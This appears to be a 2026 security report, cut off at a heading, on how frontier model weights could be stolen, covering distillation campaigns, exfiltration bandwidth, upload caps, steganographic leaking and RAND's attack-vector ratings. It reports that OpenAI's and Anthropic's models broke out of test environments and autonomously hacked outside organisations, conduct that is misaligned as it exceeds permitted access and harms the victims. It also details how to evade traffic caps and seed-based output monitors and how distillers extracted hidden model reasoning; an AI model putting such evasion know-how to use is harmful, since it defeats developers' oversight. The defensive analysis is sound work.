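In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation, and called it a "significant security incident", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, and two of the organisations hadn't noticed. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations, so these cases don't fit the usual attacker categories of criminal, spy and insider.

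### Too few cases for a rate

A developer that vets only its own employees would have missed the outsiders in five cases. Meta's researchers, Mistral's customer and Anthropic's contractors already had permission to use a system or hold a copy. Cathedral and GTG-50020 had no such permission for the systems they entered, but both found openings in products or services outside the leading developer's own systems.

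Two of the three known leaks of weights came from outsiders who were allowed to have copies. That is reason enough to check who holds access, but it doesn't establish how often outsiders cause leaks. Even if the three were a random sample of all leaks, the 95% confidence interval for outsiders' true share would run from about 9% to 99%.

All three cases became public when somebody posted the files. A spy or a competitor would have kept the files private, so the cases aren't a random sample.

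Calculating a leak rate would also require knowing how many people or companies could have leaked the weights, and for how long. Meta's approved researchers, a few of Mistral's customers and the staff of a company that does not share its weights are very different groups, so their combined leaks would not show the risk for any one of them.

AI developers also differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic accounts for three of the nine incidents in the table, and it published much of the evidence on GTG-50020. Attackers may prefer Anthropic as a target, or it may only report more incidents. OpenAI's forum intrusion stayed secret for over a year, and other developers may have had similar incidents that no newspaper has found.

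### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In March 2023, for example, Stanford researchers trained a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic calls the method legitimate but objects to companies that do it covertly and without permission.

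On 8 September 2026, the FBI, CISA and the NSA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. MeriTalk lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI models, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory also specified which models each company had targeted.

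Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House had made a similar accusation in April, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so earlier in the year. The September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, went further and claimed that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. This claim is harder to establish than the copying itself, because it depends on how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

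Anthropic's most quoted figure, 151 million exchanges, covers only Alibaba. Anthropic published separate counts for four others. The last column shows each count divided by the length of its period, on the assumption that the figures for May to July cover all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
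| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's campaign involved about a twelfth as many exchanges as Alibaba's in total, but more than half as many per day. The counts also don't measure how much training material each company got. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to have Claude clean up answers it had already collected.

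Anthropic doesn't offer its service in China, so the companies mostly went through intermediaries that opened accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen API keys. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 each. Moonshot allegedly got realistic questions by forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them over ten days. The customers received Claude's answers but thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

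The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before it answers, because a student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Anthropic hides the full reasoning and sends customers a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original text. Alibaba instead added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible answer.

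China's government responded to the agencies the next day. The foreign ministry rejected "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

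The ministry is right about the technique, but its reply doesn't address the fake accounts, the stolen cards or the forwarding of customers' requests. However, much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and has the only full record of the exchanges. Outsiders can't easily check how it linked an account to a particular company. Anthropic says it made those links with high confidence, and it describes the methods in enough detail that the accused companies could rebut it point by point.

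For a competitor, distillation has advantages over stealing weights. It requires no break-in and can resume from new accounts when the old ones are banned. But it produces only a partial copy, and the competitor still needs its own model, chips and engineers. Anthropic considers it a danger in itself that the copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards.

Distillation also works only on models that the competitor can query. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which is publicly available but has stronger safeguards, then gave up and switched to models it considered less protected. Anyone who wants the abilities of a model withheld from the public has to get access as the Mythos contractors did, or steal the weights.

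Better defences against distillation could therefore make weights a more attractive target. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects this because stricter identity checks and better-hidden reasoning make the alternatives to theft harder. The effect may be small for a company that can buy thousands of fake accounts but cannot break into a data centre, and would be larger for a state that can do both but has so far found distillation easier.

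## How stealing model weights differs from stealing files or keys

A thief could reach model weights by any of the usual routes, but getting them out is harder than with most other assets, because a frontier model's weights are so large that the owner may have time to stop the theft partway through.

### How long the copying takes

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) multiplied by the space each one takes up. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 9.3 days.

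| Asset | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 0.1 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signing key | 2 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |
| The Microsoft source code that Lapsus$ published | 37 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 34 days |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 2.5 years |

An interruption also hurts a thief of weights more than a thief of documents. Half of Ding's documents might still have helped a competitor, whereas Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. An alarm on the fifth day of a nine-day transfer can therefore still save the model if somebody acts on it before the transfer finishes. LastPass's security team heard about one alarm 18 days late, and a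 nine-day transfer would have finished by then.

Size alone doesn't stop thieves, though. In February 2026 an account called FlamingChina posted samples of what it said were more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. Experts who examined samples and spoke to the alleged hacker said the theft seemed to have gone unnoticed for months, according to Egypt Independent. Slashdot's *Hacker Steals 10 Petabytes of Data From China's Tianjin Supercomputer Center* (2026) reports that CNN could not verify the data's origin, although it initially seemed genuine to the experts. The total is the hacker's own figure, and according to VPN Central's *Hackers claim to have stolen 10 petabytes of data from China’s Tianjin*, no independent audit has confirmed it.

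The hacker reportedly said the copying took about six months. That would average 5 gigabits per second, fast enough to move the trillion-parameter model in under half an hour. Even if the hacker exaggerated the total a hundredfold, the stolen data would still be a hundred times the size of that model. The centre serves more than 6,000 clients, so large transfers may have looked normal. The size of a developer's weights helps protect them only if the developer limits outgoing traffic or watches it closely.

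### Capping outgoing traffic

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a fixed limit on how much data can leave the machines holding the weights. If the only cable out carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, stealing 1 terabyte takes at least ten days, even for a thief who controls every computer inside. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware-enforced output limits, because an intruder who has taken over a server could switch off a software limit. Anthropic introduced an early version of such limits in 2025 and explains that unusually heavy traffic can also reveal a theft and let its systems block the transfer.

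A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap at that level would delay a thief by only one day. A reader of the post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes both for a model and for each data centre's daily output, so the delay could be anywhere from a tenth of a day to ten days.

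A developer can tighten the cap on outgoing data by compressing answers before they leave and unpacking them outside. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed real chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size by using a language model to predict the words. With that compression, a theft that would have taken one day would take ten. They also tried having a weaker model outside the protected area ask the stronger model inside yes-or-no questions, so that only the one-bit replies had to leave. This could stretch the delay to about 250 days, but it worked on only some of the test problems.

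The Redwood post gave a 25% chance that a cap on uploads could cheaply force thieves to break into the building instead, and a 60% chance that a serious effort to limit uploads would be useful even if it didn't guarantee this. These were one non-specialist's guesses, and the post acknowledges that developers could make better estimates from their private traffic data.

### Ways around the cap

A thief can also compress the weights. Developers want a compressed model that still runs well, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues report that this allows compression of 16 times or more, which they estimate could shorten a theft from months to days. They start from two bytes per parameter, so the trillion-parameter model would shrink to one bit per parameter, or 125 gigabytes. Transferring it at 10 megabits per second would take 28 hours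 instead of 9.3 days.

The evidence for this comes from small models. One with 1.5 billion parameters lost little accuracy, but one with 7 billion lost some even at the mildest compression, perhaps because it got much less repair training. Larger models seemed easier to compress in other measurements, but Brown and colleagues did not test the whole process on a frontier model.

A thief can get around a cap on the data leaving each server by splitting the transfer across many servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, about the size of a short video. The cap has to cover the total traffic leaving the site.

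A thief can also spread the copying over months, but this gives the owner more time to discover it. If the owner has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected in *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a nine-day theft succeeds 91% of the time and a 200-day theft only 13%. This calculation overstates the advantage of speed, because faster copying creates heavier traffic, which is easier to notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out.

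A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from walking out with the weights, since 1 terabyte fits on a thumb drive. Redwood Research suggests a building with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. RAND recommends having guards sweep data centres for unauthorised devices at SL3 and banning devices near the weights at SL4.

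An intruder may not need to move the weights to use them. Redwood Research warns that someone who has taken over the data centre could run the model there without monitoring, much as the Bybit thieves used signing keys they never copied.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls a server that answers customers can hide the weights in the answers. Often several tokens would be reasonable as the next one in a language model's answer, and the thief can encode the weights in the choice among them. The answers still read normally, and an accomplice with a customer account collects them.

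The owner can check for this by repeating the work on a second, trusted server. A model picks each token partly at random, but if the owner records the starting number (the "seed") for the random choices, the second server can make the same choices and compare the results. Uncompromised servers also sometimes produce different tokens because of tiny rounding differences, and a careful thief can hide data in those mismatches. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculated that such checks would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200, so a 1-terabyte model that could otherwise be stolen in a day would take over 200 days.

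Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested an alarm that adds up weak evidence over many answers. They ran it on four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. When the simulated attacker didn't know the seed, the alarm caught every theft, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never went off when there was no theft. A simple alarm they built from the 2025 method missed all of these thefts and went off in every sequence of answers without a theft. The 2025 paper didn't specify how to combine warnings over time, so this result shows a weakness in one way of using the method but doesn't disprove the 200-fold figure.

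An attacker who knew the seed did much better. On one of the four models, the new alarm detected none of this attacker's thefts within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. A longer test might have detected some.

At that rate, stealing a whole model would still be slow. If 1 terabyte of text is about 500 billion tokens, a thief who used every token sent to every customer would get about 1.9 gigabytes a day. Stealing the full model would take almost a year and a half, or about two months after 16-fold compression. Stealing a 256-bit key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, the length of a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that limits this low don't protect small secrets.

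### Where the copies are

These defences mostly concern servers that answer customers, but RAND lists four other environments that hold weights. The staff and suppliers in the table are typical examples and vary between developers.

| Environment | Why the weights are there | Who works with them | Suppliers involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer is creating them and saves copies along the way | Engineers who run the training | Data-centre operators, makers of chips and network equipment |
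| Research | Staff adapt and study finished models | Researchers, who may want flexible access | The same, plus makers of research software |
| Internal use | Staff use the model in their own work | Many employees as users, few as administrators | Data-centre operators, makers of internal tools |
| Public service | The model answers customers | Operations engineers; customers only send requests | Cloud companies that host the model |
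| Customer premises | Another organisation runs the model itself | The customer's administrators | The customer's own contractors and hosts |

Limits on outgoing data work best on the servers that handle customer requests. Brown and colleagues note that these servers do one narrow job, so unusual types of traffic stand out, although the volume varies a lot. During training and research, staff may have good reasons to move whole models between sites, and a theft could look like one of these transfers. Redwood Research suggests physically carrying finished weights from the training site to the site that serves customers, so that neither needs a connection fast enough to send them.

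When a model runs on a customer's premises, the developer doesn't control the outgoing connection. The Mistral model leaked from a customer's copy, so a cap on Mistral's own outgoing connection would have made no difference. Brown and colleagues suggest giving each copy a watermark that records when and where the copy was made. In their test the watermark survived further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

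Suppliers matter in every row because their staff may have physical access to the machines even without permission to open the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about the company's safety policy, argues that the corporate spies Anthropic promises to resist include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run much of the world's cloud computing and also develop AI. The argument shows that these companies could be a route to a developer's weights, but it isn't evidence that any of them has tried to steal weights.

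### Methods fit in a conversation

Algorithmic insights, the methods behind a model, lack the protection that size gives to model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the attention mechanism, a central idea in modern language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

A 2026 report for RAND lists 44 attack vectors, which are individual techniques that a thief might combine. Most come from RAND's earlier list of ways to steal model weights. The six new ones include drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, learning them from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. A spy could learn a useful training method from a screen in a minute, but couldn't copy a model's weights that way, because there can be a trillion of them.

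The 20 specialists consulted for the report rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of thefts, but they fit the allegations about photographed secrets at TSMC and a hidden recorder at OpenAI. Human routes can also give a thief access to weights, but someone still has to move the files.

Ding's case shows that trusted staff can steal, but his method of pasting text into notes would not work for weights. At 3,000 characters a page and one byte per character, 1 terabyte would fill more than 300 million pages, and Ding took about 14,000 in a year. An employee who wanted the weights would have to copy them in bulk from a server, which RAND's copy-blocking interfaces are meant to prevent.

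Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would protect insights mainly by dividing them up so that few people know everything. At their highest security level, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments. This is a heavy burden for researchers, who often need to combine ideas. Weights need less of this division because a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. But the two aren't fully separate, because a thief with the weights can work out some of the methods used to make them.

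Insights can be worth stealing even though they go out of date. According to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. On that trend, a competitor who stole two years' worth of methods could match a model's performance using an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

### What the thief needs afterwards

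A thief can use a stolen signing key at once, but running stolen weights takes computers with enough memory to hold them. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen of them would barely hold the trillion-parameter model, and the thief would need a few more to run it. A criminal gang could rent that many. Serving millions of users would take far more, so the need for chips limits a would-be competitor much more than someone who wants the model for a few cyberattacks.

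The thief also needs software that matches the model's architecture. Free programs can run many published models, but somebody would have to adapt them to a design the developer has kept secret. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is much smaller and more people need to know it. A thief who can reach the weights may therefore also be able to take the code that runs them, which would add almost no transfer time.

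The remaining requirement is know-how. One of the developer's own engineers would have it, and so would a state with its own AI laboratories, but an ordinary extortion gang might have to hire someone or sell the files. Heavy compression makes the files harder to sell, because the buyer would get a damaged model and need training data, more chips and people who know how to repair it.

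## Ranking the likely routes to frontier model weights

For its 2024 study, RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method of stealing model weights. The answers are a good starting point for a ranking because, unlike breach statistics, they concern weights directly. But they don't give the chance of a complete theft, and they predate AI models that can take over a network on their own.

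### What RAND's experts thought

Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two experts on insider threats.

RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine groups, ranging from unpatched software to military takeover. It included a vector if it could find a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret. Each vector has a score for each of five classes of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table sorts 12 of the vectors by route.

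| Route | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credentials | Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws | Flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws | Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Suppliers | Services and equipment the victim uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
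| Suppliers | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Insiders | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Insiders | Getting a candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical access | Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical access | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Other | Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The high scores are less alarming than they look because RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. A crime syndicate's score of 5 for deceiving staff therefore means a better than 80% chance of one useful deception. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI developers at roughly SL3, so they should be harder to steal from.

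Low scores can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but that score covers any chance of success from zero to 20%. If an attacker has a 10% chance per attempt and makes ten independent attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once is 65%. RAND thinks a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The scores hardly rank the routes for the strongest attackers, OC5, because 20 of the 38 vectors have the top score, including flaws, credentials, suppliers and insiders. In the OC3 column, RAND scored each vector for the most capable attacker in the class, which may be a criminal gang for one vector and a disloyal employee for another, so the column can't rank the routes for either one.

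The experts mostly agreed about purely digital attacks, and they agreed more about weak attackers than about state attackers. Their opinions on human, physical and supplier routes varied widely, so the scores in those rows are less reliable. They disagreed especially about side channels and zero-days at scale.

A side channel is a physical trace that a computer leaves as it works, such as sound, heat or electricity use. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo described research in which malware on a phone identified a password from the sound of someone typing it on a nearby computer. A thief would more plausibly use this method to get a password or encryption key than to collect terabytes of weights.

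An attacker with zero-days at scale has a steady supply and doesn't need to search for each one. Nevo's example is a Chinese regulation that requires researchers and companies with any presence in China to report flaws to the government, which passes them on to its hackers. An attacker can also break into the systems that receive such reports. The F5 intruder did something similar when it took the company's own records of unfixed flaws.

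General agreement emerged among the study's experts that insiders were a significant source of risk and that countering them deserved significant effort. Only two of the 32 experts specialised in insider threats, so the agreement isn't just specialists promoting their own subject.

RAND also warns against ranking the routes from publicly known cases alone. Many of its national-security experts said the public never learned of the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about. Such a ranking would therefore place advanced methods too low.

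### What has changed since 2024

RAND's scores for weak attackers are probably out of date. RAND gave amateurs a 1 for finding a zero-day and a 2 for widening their access inside a network. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over AISI's test network for $168, which an amateur could easily afford. Even allowing for the test's easier conditions, the 2 for widening access looks too low.

OpenAI's models also did this kind of work against a real company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that they first broke out of a testing environment, and *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the attack as autonomous.

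AI has probably changed the human routes less. It can help a caller impersonate an employee, but it doesn't obviously make an engineer easier to bribe.

RAND may also have scored criminals too low on placing a candidate in a job. It gave OC3 attackers a 1, but a gang could copy the North Korean hiring scheme, which needs little more than a borrowed identity, a competent programmer and someone to look after a laptop.

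The supplier scores can be partly checked against a newer panel, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about algorithmic insights. Those specialists thought even amateurs could compromise the software supply chain, whereas RAND's 2024 panel gave amateurs a 1 for attacks through outside code. Such attacks may have become easier between the two studies. The difference could also arise because the panels considered different assets, since a malicious package on a researcher's laptop may find notes and code but probably not the weights.

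### Attempts and success

A route that attackers seldom try can still produce the most thefts if it usually works. A ranking therefore needs two numbers for each route:

**expected thefts per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt gets the weights out**

A route's share is its expected thefts divided by the total for all routes.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer version of the formula with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success, and the harm from each success. The version here combines the first two and leaves out harm because every theft it counts is of the same asset. The harm would still vary with the thief, since a state and an extortion gang would use a model differently.

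Each attempt is counted under only one route, since otherwise the shares could add up to more than 100%. The route is whatever first gave the thief access to the developer's systems. A theft by an engineer whom a state has bribed counts under insiders. A theft through a flaw in purchased software counts under software flaws, unless the thief broke into the supplier first.

All the attempts and success rates in this table are invented.

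| Route | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected thefts per year | Share | Share if insiders succeed half as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 2 | 5% | 0.10 | 40% | 25% |
| Stolen credentials | 40 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 16% | 20% |
| Software flaws | 20 | 0.3% | 0.06 | 24% | 30% |
| Suppliers | 10 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 20% | 25% |
| All routes | 72 | – | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

The total is one theft every four years on average. Insiders make only 2 of the 72 attempts but account for 40% of the expected thefts, while stolen credentials account for more than half the attempts and 16% of the expected thefts. Ranking the routes by attempts alone would put credentials first and insiders last.

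This order is sensitive to the estimates, though. If insiders succeed in 2.5% of attempts instead of 5%, software flaws rank first with a 30% share. Nobody knows the insider success rate to within a factor of two, and the number of attempts is no easier to estimate. If insiders make one attempt every two years instead of two a year, their share falls to 14%, while eight attempts a year would raise it to 73%.

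Murray and colleagues had the same difficulty when they asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor in one attack scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The numbers here are invented, so they deserve even less trust.

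The formula is still useful for estimating the effect of a change. In Murray and colleagues' models, AI can raise both the number of attacks and their chance of success. If AI doubled both for stolen credentials and software flaws but left insiders and suppliers unchanged, credentials and flaws would each produce four times as many thefts, and the total would rise from 0.25 to 0.55 a year. Flaws would then account for 44% of thefts, credentials 29%, insiders 18% and suppliers 9%. The insider share would fall by more than half even though insiders stole as often as before.

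### Criminals, lone insiders and states

The table ranks routes separately for each type of attacker because attackers differ greatly. The rankings are our own judgement and assume a leading developer with roughly SL3 protection. The word in brackets shows how confident we are in a route's rank. Because lone insiders are already inside the organisation, the table ranks their ways of reaching the weights.

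| Place | Criminals | Lone insiders | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stolen credentials (moderate) | Their own permissions (high) | Software flaws (moderate) |
| 2 | Suppliers and contractors (low) | A colleague's access or an exposed password (low) | Recruited or planted insiders (low) |
| 3 | Software flaws (low) | Hacking from inside (low) | Suppliers (low) |
| 4 | Bribed insiders (low) | – | Phishing and stolen credentials (low) |

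**Criminals** have the best-documented record of getting in with stolen credentials. Voice phishing, e-mail phishing and stolen credentials together account for 54% of Mandiant's cloud cases, and weights are usually stored on similar systems. Lapsus$ stole source code this way, and a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used one token to take control of a company's cloud in three hours. Confidence is only moderate because none of these attackers is known to have stolen a frontier model. Hardware security keys should also stop the simplest phishing, and RAND already includes them in its SL2 measures for sensitive access.

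Suppliers come second because criminals and other outsiders have already got close to AI developers through them. GTG-50020 stole from an evaluation vendor, and the people who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview worked for data-labelling vendors. But both cases involved use of a model, and a vendor that can send requests to a model may have no connection to the weights.

Software flaws and suppliers could easily swap places in this ranking. About a third of all breaches start with a software flaw, but only 6% of Mandiant's cloud cases do. AI is making new flaws cheaper to find, which should help criminals more than states because states could already afford them.

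Bribery ranks last for criminals, despite RAND's score of 4. Lapsus$ advertised for insiders, but an engineer who takes a stranger's money risks going to prison and losing a well-paid career. A gang also has to reveal its interest to everyone it approaches, any of whom may tell the employer.

Criminals may not try to steal weights very often. In a forum post on the motives for stealing weights, Banerjee argues that thieves wouldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model. But they could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. Extortion wouldn't require the chips and expertise needed to run the model, so the difficulty of using weights doesn't rule criminals out.

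**Lone insiders** have mostly copied files they already had access to. Ding did this at Google, Li allegedly did it at xAI, and the employee who leaked Mistral's model worked for a customer that had its own copy. This is the only ranking in the table made with high confidence. RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At SL3, interfaces should let researchers use the weights without copying them. An insider who wanted to steal them would then need another route, such as a colleague's account, a password in a chat message or a less protected copy of the files. RAND gives OC3 attackers a 3 for finding such a copy. If the prosecutors are right, the TSMC case shows that former colleagues can be persuaded to help. But that case involved photographs of documents, and no insider is known to have reached frontier weights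 through someone else's access.

Hacking from inside ranks third because most employees have lacked the skill, but that may change quickly. In AISI's test, the models started with a connection to the network and no password. Almost every employee has a connection, and most also have a password. An employee without access to the weights could try to gain it with an AI model and a few hundred dollars, but success would depend on the model complying and on nobody responding to the alarms.

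When **states** hack, they most often get in through software flaws, which were the starting point for 70% of the espionage breaches in Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report. Hackers can also work from their own country, where they are safe from the kind of arrest that ended Xu Yanjun's recruiting.

Insiders rank a close second and may belong first. Verizon's figure excludes insider misuse, so it can't settle the order. RAND gives bribery a 4 for a standard state operation and a 5 for a top-priority one. The Jiangsu office allegedly used both hackers and recruited insiders in its campaign to steal jet engine technology. The better a developer isolates its weights from the internet, the more a state would need someone who works near them. At a developer with SL4 protection, insiders would probably rank first.

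Experts in AI security take both state attackers and the risk from insiders seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society, ranks a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important measure. Its list also includes vetting staff who have access to sensitive AI capabilities.

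Attacks through suppliers are the third most likely route. Russian spies who compromised SolarWinds' software could choose among thousands of networks, and they used that access to reach Microsoft's source code. AI developers may be unusually exposed to such attacks. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", because training software depends on a huge number of other packages and nobody usually audits the built-in software of AI chips. But a supplier attack takes patience, and a state that wants only one company's weights gains little from access to thousands of other organizations' networks.

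Phishing ranks last of the four routes only as a way for states to get in. Once inside, a spy would almost certainly use stolen credentials to move around. The order is uncertain because Aurora needed a deceptive message as well as a zero-day, and Storm-0558 returned to phishing as soon as Microsoft disabled the key the group had stolen. Side channels and armed break-ins would rank below all four, since RAND gives each a score of 2 for a standard state operation.

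This ranking assumes the attacker is a foreign state. RAND points out that a developer will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. Those services may not need to hide, and they could approach the developer's staff and suppliers far more easily.

Combining the three columns would require an estimate of how many attempts each kind of attacker makes, which nobody has published. Banerjee doubts that AI will let large numbers of weak attackers steal weights from leading developers, and thinks states would be the worse threat even if it did. That is a reasonable guess about harm, but it doesn't show which attacker would succeed first.

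### Can old thefts predict a new kind?

One objection is that model weights are a new kind of asset, so the rates at which thieves took source code or customer records may not apply to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025. The NovelAI break-in looks like an exception, but the company's image generator was not a well-guarded frontier model.

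The absence of recorded cases is not enough to estimate how often weights are stolen. Suppose five leading developers had each guarded valuable weights for three years, a total of 15 developer-years. If victims discovered every theft, a record of zero would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one theft per developer every five years. If they discovered only one theft in ten, the true rate could be as high as two per developer per year.

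Expert judgement is the usual substitute for historical data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' study, uses it because such data are scarce. But experts learned most of what they know from the same past thefts, so asking them doesn't fully answer the objection. RAND partly addressed this problem by overruling experts who called an attack infeasible when attackers had already carried it out.

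A better reply is to divide the theft into steps and ask which are new. The invented 0.3% success rate for software flaws could be the product of a 30% chance of getting into the developer's network, a 5% chance of reaching the weights from there, and a 20% chance of getting them out. Past thefts are good evidence for the first step, because AI developers use the same kinds of login pages, firewalls and purchased software as other organisations. They are weaker evidence for the second, which depends on how a developer stores its weights. The third differs most from past thefts, because Brown and colleagues are right that a model is harder to send out of a data centre than a customer's records.

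An error in that third step doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If the chance of getting the weights out were 10% instead of 20% for every route, the expected number of thefts would halve, but each route's share would stay the same. The shares change only if the error affects some routes more than others.

Model weights are so large that a limit on network traffic can slow a hacker abroad, but it doesn't slow an employee who carries them out on a drive. If insiders accounted for 40% of successful thefts, and such a limit halved the success rate of every other route, the insider share would rise to 57%. The size of the weights therefore probably justifies ranking insiders higher than the record of other thefts suggests, at least until the developer also searches people as they leave.

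The objection is harder to answer when it concerns attackers' choices, because records of past thefts can't settle how often attackers will try to steal weights. Attackers may value weights very differently from anything they have stolen before. Attempts could jump if a new model gave its owner a military advantage, or stay low while distillation gives competitors part of what they want.

Attackers also respond to defences. If Larkfield fixed its software flaws quickly, a gang might move on to a company that hadn't, but a state that wanted Larkfield's model in particular would try an employee or a supplier next. Closing the top route in the table would therefore reduce the risk from criminals more than the risk from states.

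## Whether AI developers' security priorities match the record

The controls that leading AI developers describe match the record of criminal theft fairly well but the record of insider theft much less well. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet reliably stop a capable state from stealing its model weights. It also publishes more detail about its controls than its main competitors do, so outsiders can examine its priorities more closely.

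### Anthropic's ten controls

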